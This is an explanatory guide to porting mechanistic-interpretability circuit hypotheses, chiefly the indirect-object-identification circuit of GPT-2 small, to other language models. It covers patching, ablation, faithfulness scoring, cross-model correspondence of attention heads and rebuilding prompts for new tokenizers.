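# Procedures for porting circuit hypotheses to a new model family

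## What is a circuit hypothesis, and what does porting one involve?

A circuit hypothesis is a testable claim about which internal parts of a language model carry out one task and how they pass information to one another. The circuit is that small set of parts and the connections between them. Such claims come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reconstruct the computation inside a trained neural network from its weights and its activations (the numbers it produces while running).

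Almost every such claim starts out as a claim about one model. The survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024) lists among the field's limitations that researchers have examined many specialised components in only a few models, and have seldom checked whether a component with a certain job in one model has a counterpart in another. Porting a hypothesis means making that check. The source model is the one researchers first made the claim about, and the target model is the one they now test it on. Both may belong to the same model family (models by one developer that share a design and usually a tokenizer, such as Llama 3 or Qwen 3). A port between families is harder, because design, vocabulary and training data can all change at once.

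### The parts of a transformer

These models are transformers. A tokenizer, a program that comes with the model, splits text into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these vectors as a residual stream, a running total at each token position. Every layer reads from this total and adds its result to it. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the running total at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to be the model's next token.

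Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information between positions. It compares a query from the current position with keys from the positions so far, attends to the positions whose keys match the query well, and copies information (the value) from them into the current position. Researchers can study which positions a head reads from separately from what it copies. The MLP block transforms the vector at each position without access to the other positions. So when a name early in a sentence affects the prediction at the end, some attention head must have moved the information between them.

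Much of this research has been done on GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Researchers label a head by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit hypothesis concerns how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". A competent reader continues with "Mary", the indirect object (the one who receives), rather than "John", the subject (the one who gives). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed the hypothesis in *Interpretability in the Wild* and named the task indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 sentences of this type, the model scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time.

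A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that GPT-2 small does roughly this with 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

| Role | Heads in GPT-2 small | What the heads do on the example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where |
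| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "and", the token after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to that "and", which gives a second route to the same record of a repeat |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", fetch the record from the second "John" and steer the name-movers away from "John" |
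| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | At "to", attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little normally; several copy "Mary" when the name-movers are out of action |

The evidence behind these rows is uneven. It is strong for the name-movers, which on average put 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. When Wang and colleagues simulated each of these heads attending fully to a name, that name was among the five highest logits in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. They skipped some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time, and they did not intervene on MLP blocks in the main experiments. Removing any single MLP block after the first did little harm, but removing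 all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task. The claim therefore covers the attention heads and leaves a large part of the model unexplained.

The row for S-inhibition heads omits a detail that matters for a port. Their output carries two kinds of information, the identity of the repeated name and the place where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two by substituting S-inhibition outputs from altered sentences. Reversing only the place information lowered the model's average margin for the right name from 3.55 to −0.99, so that it favored the wrong name on average, while reversing only the identity information lowered the margin to 1.77. Testing only whether a head in the target model turns attention away from "John" would not show which kind of information that head relies on.

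Wang and colleagues found the backup heads unexpectedly when they disabled all three name-movers at once to check for copies they had missed. The margin for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers suspect that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, produced the backup heads, but they did not establish the cause. The negative heads may hedge the prediction, which would reduce the model's training loss when it is wrong, but this is also a guess. A head can look unimportant because a backup head replaces it when it is disabled, and a circuit can look better than the whole model because the researcher has left out the negative heads.

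This account is a hypothesis rather than just a diagram because it yields predictions. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence that repeated the indirect object's name, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two clauses. The share of prompts on which the model scored the subject above the indirect object rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the inserted sentence repeated the subject's name instead, the share was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the increase. They concede that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit.

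### Patching, ablation and the logit difference

Most of the evidence for circuits comes from interventions, in which researchers change something inside the model during a run and observe how its answer changes. They begin with a matched pair of prompts, an ordinary "clean" prompt and a "corrupted" prompt that differs only in the information that decides the answer. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) pair the example above with "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer becomes "John". Only one word differs, so the rest of what the model has to process stays the same, including the English, the shop, the gift and the need for a name.

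Activation patching then takes two prompts and three runs, as *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these techniques for non-experts, sets out:

1. Run the model on one prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the other prompt and note the answer.
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace the output of one component with its saved output from the first run, let the later layers recompute, and see how far the answer moves.

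The direction of the swap determines what a patching experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call inserting clean activations into a corrupted run denoising; it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the right answer. Noising inserts corrupted activations into a clean run and tests whether the component is necessary. The two methods can give different results. If the model needs both of two heads, restoring only one has no effect, so single-head denoising misses both, while noising finds them. If either head is enough, as with a name-mover and its backup, noising one of them shows no effect and denoising is the better test.

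The choice of corrupted prompt also determines what the experiment can detect. In one of Heimersheim and Nanda's variants for IOI, changing who does the giving alters both the name of the indirect object and its position in the sentence. In another, the first two names are also swapped ("Mary and John … Mary"), which changes the name but not the position, so the experiment doesn't detect heads that track only position. Wang and colleagues mostly used sentences with three unrelated names, so no name is repeated.

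Path patching narrows the same intervention to test a single connection. The researcher changes what one component receives from another while keeping the model's other heads at their original outputs. Wang and colleagues used this method to build their circuit backwards from the logits. They first found the heads that affect the logits directly, then the heads that affect those heads.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crudest form sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value that may differ from what later layers normally receive, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They preferred mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts. Averaging over sentences with three unrelated names preserves the information that a name belongs in this position but removes the information about which name it is. A researcher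 can also substitute the output from one other prompt, which is the same operation as noising.

To measure the effect, researchers mostly use the logit difference, which is the logit (score) of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. This measure ignores components that raise the scores of all candidate answers equally. Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, their effects on the logit difference also roughly add up. Effects on probability don't add up this way. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference can also mislead. On a corrupted prompt, damage that flattens all of the model's scores lowers the wrong answer's logit, which looks like a partial repair, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

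In an invented example, a model gives "Mary" a logit of 15.0 and "John" 11.5 on the clean prompt, a logit difference of 3.5. On the corrupted prompt, the difference is −3.0. A researcher reruns the clean prompt but replaces one head's output with its output from the corrupted run. The logits become 13.8 and 12.6, so the difference falls to 1.2. This drop of 2.3 is about 35% of the 6.5 gap between the clean and corrupted runs. For a head with no part in the task, the same replacement might lower the difference only from 3.5 to 3.4.

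### Scoring a whole circuit

Single interventions show that parts matter. Whether the listed parts are enough is a question about faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that survives when only the circuit is left intact. The usual formula comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the chosen measure, such as the logit difference, averaged over a set of prompts. M is the intact model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, with everything ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the empty circuit, and 1 means it matches the intact model. If the invented model above scores 3.5 intact, 0.3 with everything ablated and 2.9 with only the circuit left, then f = (2.9 − 0.3) / (3.5 − 0.3) = 2.6 / 3.2, or about 0.81.

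Published figures are not always comparable. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit achieves 87% of GPT-2 small's performance, but they calculated this from the gap between the circuit's score and the model's, 0.46 out of 3.56, without subtracting an empty circuit's score. Their method gives the same result as one that subtracts it only if the empty circuit scores zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) sets the zero point at the whole model's score on corrupted prompts, which is usually lower than an ablated model's score. Comparing a source model with a target model requires using the same definition for both.

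The score can also exceed 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 0.20 for one type of misleading sentence and 3.48 for another, using the formula of Marks and colleagues for both. At 3.48, the circuit alone favours one continuation far more strongly than the full model does, so it matches the model no better than a circuit scoring well below 1. A high score also does not show how much the intact model depends on the circuit, since other components may compensate. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) therefore also measures the opposite intervention, patching the circuit and leaving the rest of the model alone. In the IOI work, for example, a cut-down version of the circuit, without backup or negative heads, was about as faithful as the full circuit, yet Wang and colleagues could easily show that it was incomplete.

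Some hypotheses concern units finer than heads. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the activation space. Marks and colleagues build circuits out of these features because people find them easier to interpret than individual neurons.

### Why a port cannot copy coordinates

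Head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) is a name-mover in GPT-2 small. The label has no meaning outside that model, so you can't port the hypothesis by testing whether layer 9, head 9 of another model moves names.

The second number, a head's index within its layer, is arbitrary even between near-identical models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that there is no reason to expect two models with the same design and training data to have the same function at the same index. The heads of a layer work in parallel and the model adds up their outputs, so swapping two heads' weights would change their numbers but not what the model computes. Which head performs which function depends on the random starting point of training.

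The layer number carries some information, since a head can only use what earlier layers have written, but models differ in depth. In GPT-2 medium, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found name-moving heads at 15.14 and 16.15, in layers that GPT-2 small does not have. The number of components differs even more across families. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count 234 attention heads and MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B and 1,188 in Qwen3 4B, compared with 156 in GPT-2 small. Like head numbers, directions in the residual stream do not carry over between models. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour, so a feature's vector from one model has no particular meaning in another.

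A researcher can carry over each component's functional role, meaning the job it does regardless of its location in the model, and the order in which these roles depend on each other. A role can move to a different component even within a single model. Tigges and colleagues found that, in the Pythia models, the heads that implement an algorithm may change during training while the algorithm stays the same.

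### The steps of a port

The work has a natural order, because each step relies on the one before.

1. State the claim. Rewrite the hypothesis without coordinates, as roles and connections, and decide beforehand which results would count against it. For IOI, one line might read: late heads attend from the last position to the name that occurs once, and raise its logit.

2. Check the behaviour. If the target model cannot do the task, there is no mechanism to look for. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, measured IOI accuracy at 0.99 for Qwen 2.5 0.5B, 0.92 for GPT-2 small, 0.83 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.71 for Llama 3.1 8B, so a larger model is not automatically a safer choice. On addition GPT-2 small scored 0.00, which rules it out as a target for an arithmetic circuit.

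3. Rebuild the prompts. Wang and colleagues used only names, places and objects that are one token long, so that positions lined up across sentences. Another tokenizer may split some of those words. Mueller and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing names that are single tokens in every model they tested.

4. Find candidates. Score every head in the target model for the behaviour that defines each role, for example how much attention it pays to the unrepeated name and whether it copies what it attends to. The output is a shortlist, because a head can show the right attention pattern and still make no difference to the answer.

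5. Retest the connections. Use path patching to see whether the candidates affect one another as the hypothesis requires, such as whether the supposed S-inhibition heads change the queries of the supposed name-movers.

6. Test the whole. Compute the faithfulness of the assembled circuit, then ablate the circuit and compare the damage with a matched control, the same intervention on randomly chosen components of the same number, type and layers. Removing that many parts of any network does some harm, and only the excess over the control counts as evidence for the circuit.

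7. Judge. Set the results against the criteria from the start, role by role and connection by connection, since a target model may have the name-movers and lack the backups. A poor result sends the researcher back to the prompts and the candidate search before it counts against the hypothesis: a name that the tokenizer has split, or a substitute head that took over, can produce the same low numbers as a circuit that does not exist.

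## Which parts of a circuit claim should hold in another model?

A sentence such as "in GPT-2 small, S-inhibition heads steer name-mover 9.9 away from the repeated name" contains at least five claims:

- The model does the task: it prefers the unrepeated name.
- The model represents a variable, here which name occurs twice, or where it first occurred.
- Some component plays a role, such as copying a name to the output.
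- Two roles are connected, so that one component changes what the other does.
- A given head, 9.9, does the copying.

The claim that a model can do the task holds for many models, but the claim about head 9.9 applies only to GPT-2 small. Pythia-160M, from another model family, also has 12 layers of 12 heads, so the two models have the same head labels, but heads with the same label can have different roles. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists heads 8.2, 8.10, 9.4 and 10.7 as Pythia-160M's name-movers, whereas 10.7 in GPT-2 small is a negative name-mover.

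The claims in between need their own tests. Researchers can look for a variable without saying which heads carry it. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) reports a search of GPT-2's activations, at seven locations in the model, for a single direction that encodes whether the subject is the first name in the sentence. If swapping activations along such a direction between two prompts changes the answer as the variable predicts, the model represents the variable and uses it. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark has separate leaderboards for methods that locate circuits and methods that locate variables.

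### Trott's five axes

Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* proposes five "axes of correspondence", or ways a mechanism in one model may match a mechanism in another. Trott imagines a researcher who finds, in layer 4 of Pythia-14M, two "noun phrase heads" that tie adjectives such as "quick" and "brown" to "fox". The table applies each axis to those heads.

| Axis | What has to match | Example of a claim |
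|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Knocking out the noun phrase heads changes both models' behaviour in similar ways |
| Developmental | When it appears in training | The heads appear after each model has seen about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | Its layer, in absolute terms or as a share of the model's depth | The heads sit halfway up the stack in each model |
| Relational | How it interacts with other components | The heads connect to simpler previous-token heads in each model |
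| Configurational | Its geometry, for example where its weights lie in the space of possible weights | The heads' weights occupy the same region in each model |

The functional axis corresponds to the claim about a role, and the relational axis to the claim about a connection. The positional axis corresponds to a looser version of the claim about a given head, with a depth instead of the exact label. No axis covers task behaviour, because the axes compare mechanisms.

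Trott thinks two circuits probably need to match only in function to count as doing the same thing, though matches on the other axes add confidence. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, match well across models. They appear in models of various sizes, at similar points in training and similar relative depths, and they depend on previous-token heads by definition. Trott knows of no work on their configuration.

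### The test on 1-back heads

Trott tried out the axes on a very simple mechanism, the 1-back head, which attends from each token to the one just before it. The test used four sizes of Pythia (14M, 70M, 160M and 410M parameters), with nine random seeds of each. Seeds are copies of a model that start from different random weights. Trott examined each of the 36 models at 16 checkpoints saved during training, using ten English stories of about 1,000 words each.

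The score for a head h on a sentence of n tokens is its average attention to the previous token:

R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed over i = 2, …, n

Here A_h(i, j) is head h's attention from token i to token j. The sum starts at the second token because the first has no predecessor. A score of 0.8 means the head puts an average of 80% of its attention on the previous token. Trott followed the highest-scoring head in each model for the timing analysis.

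Timing was similar across all four model sizes, with strong 1-back attention appearing at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation across all the models. Trajectories had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The shared onset is better evidence than these correlations, since any two curves that start low, rise and level off will correlate strongly. However, larger models developed 1-back attention earlier and faster, and reached a higher peak.

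Layer position was less consistent. In Pythia-14M, which has six layers, the strongest heads appeared in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across model sizes, the strongest heads tended to be in the middle layers, but their positions otherwise had little in common. The positional results, but not the timing results, also changed when Trott scored heads by the ratio of 1-back attention to self-attention.

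The study did not test the other three axes. It measured where heads attend but did not remove any to see whether the model's predictions got worse, so it does not establish their function. All 36 models also share a family and a training corpus, which makes agreement on timing more likely.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found a similar split for a harder ability, working out the meaning of ambiguous words. Across seeds of Pythia-14M, this ability developed along much the same course, but the layer with the key attention heads varied.

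Depth is still useful for finding candidates. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) retrained small GPT-style models from different seeds and searched each copy for the head whose attention pattern best matched a given head. Most of the best matches came from a similar layer. The matches were weakest in the middle of the network. In one eight-layer model, average similarity was about 0.70 in layer 5, compared with 1.0 in layer 1. A researcher can start the search at the corresponding depth, but finding nothing there is weak evidence that the new model lacks the role.

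### Ranking and amount in two code models

Two models can also agree on which things matter most but disagree on how much they matter. In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) separates these questions by studying two programming languages, Python and Rust, in each of two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. The study covers 58 grammatical concepts in Python and 57 in Rust, such as loops, imports and return statements.

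For each concept, Wilam generated prompts that use it and "checker" prompts that contain only its keyword, for example the word "for" in a comment. A neuron counts as active if its value in the MLP output is above 0.5 or below −0.5. Let A be the set of neurons that are active on all the concept prompts, and B the set active on all the checker prompts. The concept fraction is then the share of A that lies outside B:

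concept fraction = |A \ B| / |A|

If A has 200 neurons and 150 of them are also in B, the fraction of A outside B is 0.25. A higher fraction means more of the circuitry responds to the construct rather than to the word.

The two models ranked the concepts in a similar order. The rank correlation of their concept fractions was 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But the fraction peaked much later in Qwen, around layer 19 of 28 for Python and 17 for Rust, than in DeepSeek, where it peaked at layers 6 to 7 of 32 for both languages. That is over 60% of the way up in Qwen and about 20% in DeepSeek. (Wilam puts the gap at 12 to 13 layers for both languages, though the peaks for Rust are only 10 or 11 apart.) Circuits also grew differently from layer to layer. For six Python concepts, Qwen had a burst of active neurons in layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek had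 almost none before layer 10.

Wilam also paired seven constructs that do equivalent jobs in the two languages, such as "def" in Python and "fn" in Rust, and measured what share of their concept-specific neurons overlapped. The average was 0.387 in DeepSeek and 0.199 in Qwen. In both models, the overlap was highest for iteration and lowest for function definition. Wilam concludes that the ranking of the pairs depends on the task and the amount of overlap depends on the model.

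The evidence for that conclusion is thin. Across the seven published pairs, the two models' rankings have a correlation of about 0.79, which is barely significant at the 5% level with so few pairs. Loop control ranks second in Qwen but fifth in DeepSeek. The difference in overlap could also come partly from the method, because a fixed threshold may select more neurons in one model than in the other, and larger sets overlap more by chance. The concept rankings are firmer because they rest on many more items, but they still cover only sets of neurons, not the connections that a full circuit hypothesis needs. Wilam ran ablation checks only for Python in Qwen, where four of seven concepts passed clearly, two passed narrowly and one failed.

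Claims about strength are better ported as rankings than as exact values. On indirect object identification (IOI), GPT-2 small relies more on where the repeated name first occurred than on which name it is, and it is reasonable to predict the same ranking in another model. The exact drops in logit difference may not carry over.

### Roles and connections in other families

Some claims about roles and connections carry over to other families. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a circuit in Qwen2.5 in which induction heads depend on "context matching" heads, which encode which of several hidden contexts is producing a sequence. The paper also reports both kinds of head in Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B and SmolLM3-3B. In all three models, ablating the context matching heads harmed the induction heads, with ablation of random heads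 as the control.

Results for IOI were less consistent. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which all scored the indirect object above the subject on at least 99.6% of prompts. Xu grouped heads by their attention patterns and ablated each group. The group whose ablation reduced accuracy most was different in each model: previous-token heads in Pythia (82 percentage points), S-inhibition heads in OLMo (32 points) and name-movers in OLMoE (18 points). The three models therefore share the behaviour but differ in how much each role matters. These results call for caution because Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts, against 99.3% in the original IOI study, so something in the prompts or the scoring must differ.

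### The IOI claim as six statements

The table below rewrites the IOI hypothesis for a target model and gives, for each statement, a result that would count against it.

| Claim | Statement about the target model | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | It gives the indirect object a higher logit than the subject, whichever name comes first | It prefers the subject about half the time, or succeeds with only one order of names |
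| Variable | At the last position, it uses a record of where the repeated name first occurred | Patching in the last position's residual stream from a prompt with the first two names swapped lowers the logit difference at no layer |
| Repeat detection | At the second "John", some heads register that the name has occurred before | Replacing all head outputs there with those from a prompt that mentions "John" only once leaves the logit difference unchanged |
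| Name-moving | Some heads attend from the last position to the unrepeated name and raise its logit | Ablating these heads, along with any that take over from them, does no more harm than a matched control |
| Connection | The heads that fetch the record of the repeat change the queries of the name-moving heads | Patching only that route leaves the name-movers' attention unchanged, although ablating the fetching heads harms the answer |
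| Depth | The name-moving heads lie in the last third of the layers | Heads that pass the name-moving test lie mostly in earlier layers |

In the test for the variable, both prompts repeat the same name and have the same right answer. Only the position of the first mention differs, so a drop in the logit difference suggests that the effect comes from information about position. Each row still needs a threshold for the size of a meaningful change, including how strong a link must be to count as replicated.

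The repeat-detection statement doesn't specify how the heads detect repeats. GPT-2 small uses both duplicate-token and induction heads, but Tigges and colleagues found no duplicate-token heads in the circuit of Pythia-160M. A statement that required them would have failed there because of that detail, even though the later steps of the algorithm were present. The table also omits the claim that the fetching heads come before the name-movers. The architecture forces that order once the connection exists, so finding it adds no evidence.

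Some results leave other statements untested rather than refuted. For example, if the target model has no name-moving heads, there is no connection to test. The depth statement can fail while everything else holds. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) ablated heads one at a time on IOI and found the most damaging one in the last of 24 layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but in the first layer in the 1.5B and 7B models. The most damaging head need not be a name-mover. Removing a head in the first layer can also disrupt everything that follows, and the control heads came from middle layers, so the result for the larger models may partly reflect general damage.

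The statements need separate verdicts, as the results for Pythia 1B show. The behaviour holds, since the model scores the right name above the wrong one on 99.8% of Xu's prompts. The name-moving heads seem to matter once the S-inhibition heads are ablated. Ablating the five strongest name-moving candidates alone raised accuracy by 7 points, which counts against the name-moving statement. But ablating them together with the S-inhibition heads cut accuracy by 53 points, compared with 33 for the S-inhibition heads alone, and left the subject scoring higher than the right name on average. Xu did not patch the route from the S-inhibition heads to the name-moving heads, so the connection between them remains untested in Pythia 1B.

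## How are the prompts rebuilt for a new tokenizer?

A prompt set written for one model can fail in another before circuit analysis begins. The Greater-Than task, which is well studied in GPT-2 small, uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where any two digits above 41 make a sensible continuation. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) reports 100% accuracy on this task for GPT-2 small and 0% for Llama 3 8B. The Llama 3 tokenizer splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token. The prompt ends in the two-digit token "17", and Llama 3 has presumably not seen one two-digit token follow another, so it produces whitespace.

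The 0% score came from a problem with the prompt and does not show that Llama 3 cannot compare numbers. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) tested the instruction-tuned 8B version on prompts like "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", and the model preferred the right answer on 98.1% of them.

Rebuilding prompts takes much of the effort in a port. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software library for circuit analysis, calls constructing well-formed prompt pairs the practical bottleneck that has largely confined circuit discovery to a few standard tasks.

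### What a patching dataset needs

The clean and corrupted prompts need the same number of tokens because patching copies activations between matching positions. Suppose a tokenizer keeps "John" whole but splits "Katherine" in two. If the corrupted prompt replaces "John" with "Katherine", every later word shifts one place to the right, and a patch meant for "store" inserts the activation of "the". The model's answer may well change, which would make the patched head look important even if it has nothing to do with names.

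Each position also has to mean the same thing in every prompt pair, because researchers average results over many pairs. For indirect object identification (IOI), Wang and colleagues tracked five single-token positions in every sentence: the indirect object, the first mention of the subject, the token after it, the second mention of the subject, and the last token. Ignoring position can change which connections rank highest. Haklay and colleagues ranked the connections in GPT-2 small on IOI in two ways, one of which let positive and negative scores at different positions cancel out. The two rankings disagreed on 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, compared with only 3.9% for rankings made by a single method on different samples of prompts.

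Single-token answers matter because the logit difference compares scores for the next token only. A tokenizer that splits numbers into digits starts both 91 and 95 with the token "9", so the logit difference between their first tokens is zero whatever the model computes.

The two prompts should differ in one controlled respect. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) shows how to check this. It studies how models label a sentence with a word such as "foo" or "bar" after seeing labelled examples in the prompt. Replacing one example's sentence with a sentence of the opposite class lowered the margin for the right label by 2.87 nats (a unit of log-probability). Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class and token length changed the margin by only 0.08 nats. The effect was therefore caused by the change in class rather than the change in wording.

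The last condition is that the target model can do the task. Researchers usually express a patch's effect as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. If a model that can't do the task has a logit difference of 0.1 on the clean prompt and −0.1 on the corrupted one, a meaningless change of 0.1 counts as half the gap.

### The rebuilding procedure

1. Test the behaviour first, on the original prompts, in both models. The scoring rule can change the verdict. The IOI accuracies that Mueller and colleagues report, such as 0.71 for Llama 3.1 8B, count an answer as right only if the model actually generates it. When they took the model's answer to be whichever candidate name it found more probable, all four models scored 1.00. The second rule is closer to the logit difference, so it is the minimum to meet. A large gap between the two rules means that the model often prefers to say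 something other than either name.

2. Tokenize every slot filler again, with its leading space. A slot filler is a word that the template swaps in and out, such as a name, a place or a number. In many tokenizers "Mary" at the start of a text and " Mary" after another word are different tokens, and one may be whole while the other splits. Mueller and colleagues checked names by placing each one in the phrase "I am {name}". The answers need the same check. Bhardia and colleagues scored " Yes" and " No" with the space included, because their prompts end at a colon with no space after it.

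3. Keep the words that pass in both tokenizers, and rerun the source model on the shorter list. Otherwise a difference between the two models may only reflect a difference between two word lists.

4. Index positions by role. Store "second mention of the subject" rather than "position 10", and work out the number for each prompt from the target model's own tokens. Printing the tokens of a few prompts beside their positions catches most mistakes.

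5. Decide on the start token and the chat template. Some tokenizers put a special beginning-of-sequence token before the text and others do not, which shifts every index by one. It can also change what the heads do. Gao and Gao found that the heads that look up labels rest their attention on position zero when they have nothing to retrieve, and it may matter whether that position holds a start token or an ordinary word. A chat template, the wrapper that instruction-tuned models normally receive, adds tokens before and after the user's text. The last position then belongs to the template, so a hypothesis about "the last word of the sentence" needs a new index. The library by Seth and colleagues detects such templates automatically, but the researcher still has to choose whether to use one.

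6. Check the answer to the corrupted prompt as well. A model can handle the clean prompt and fail on its partner. On multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, Qwen 2.5 0.5B answered every clean prompt correctly in the tests by Mueller and colleagues. When the options carried random letters such as E, Z, F and L instead of A to D, its accuracy fell to 0.52. Gemma 2 2B dropped from 1.00 to 0.70, while Llama 3.1 8B barely changed (0.92 to 0.90). The same corrupted prompts would serve Llama well and Qwen badly.

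7. Report how many prompts each step removed, separately for each model and each reason. If the target tokenizer removed half of the names, readers need to know that before they compare the two circuits.

### A worked example with digits

Bhardia and colleagues' prompts satisfy most of these conditions. The researchers tested six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on 1,000 random questions of the form "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and kept models that scored at least 98%. They made each pair by swapping the two numbers. The answer is always "Yes" for the clean prompt (e.g. "Is 1987 > 1923?") and "No" for the corrupted prompt (e.g. "Is 1923 > 1987?"). Because both numbers have four digits, the swap doesn't change the prompt's length. Both prompts also contain the same digits, so a component that reacts only to which digits are present has little influence on the result.

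The researchers then patched clean activations into the corrupted runs. They report that patching the first digit of each number noticeably changed the logit difference in every family. Those digits were at positions 3 and 9 in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and at positions 3 and 7 in Llama 3 8B. The researchers do not list the tokens, but Mueller and colleagues state that Qwen and Gemma split numbers into single digits, and Haklay and colleagues give the three-plus-one split for Llama 3.

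The table below is a reconstruction from those rules. It assumes one start token, no chat template, and a separate token for the space before each number.

| Position | Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | start token | start token |
| 1 | Is | Is |
| 2 | space | space |
| **3** | **1** | **192** |
| 4 | 9 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | > |
| 6 | 3 | space |
| 7 | > | **198** |
| 8 | space | 7 |
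| 9 | **1** | ? |
| 10 | 9 | Answer |
| 11 | 8 | : |
| 12 | 7 | |
| 13 | ? | |
| 14 | Answer | |
| 15 | : | |

The reconstruction matches the published positions for four-digit numbers in all three families and for two-digit numbers in Qwen 2.5 3B (positions 3 and 7). It does not match the eight-digit case. It puts the start of the second number at position 13, but the published position is 11, where the reconstruction has the ">" sign. The published position may be an error, or the actual tokens may differ from those in the table. Anyone who repeats the experiment can check by printing the tokens.

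If the table is right, the "first digit" position in Llama 3 holds three digits. Patching at the first layer has the same effect as changing the token in the prompt. In Qwen, patching positions 3 and 9 swaps a "1" with another "1", so the prompt stays "Is 1923 > 1987?". In Llama, the same operation swaps "192" with "198", so the prompt becomes "Is 1983 > 1927?" and the right answer changes from "No" to "Yes".

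Patching position 3 has exactly zero effect at every layer, because this pair of prompts is identical in Qwen up to and including that position, and a position can draw only on itself and earlier ones. Patching position 9 may have an effect in later layers, since that position can pick up information about the first number from the tokens before it.

Most random pairs are less extreme, because their first digits differ. If the numbers are drawn evenly from 1000 to 9999, the first digits match in about one pair in nine, and the first three digits match in about one pair in 900. A first digit carries about 3.2 bits of information (log₂ 9) and a three-digit prefix about 9.8 (log₂ 900), so the same patch moves roughly three times as much information in Llama 3. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to the most significant digit is preserved across the models they tested. For Llama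 3, their patch supports only the weaker claim that the logit difference responds to the first three digits taken together.

One way to make the comparison fairer is to patch the same digits in each model, which are at positions 3 to 5 and 9 to 11 in Qwen and Gemma and at positions 3 and 7 in Llama. The other is to build corrupted prompts that change only the leading digit, such as changing "Is 1923 > 1987?" to "Is 2923 > 1987?". The token at position 3 then changes from "1" to "2" in Qwen and from "192" to "292" in Llama. This method loses one advantage of the swap, because the two prompts no longer contain the same digits.

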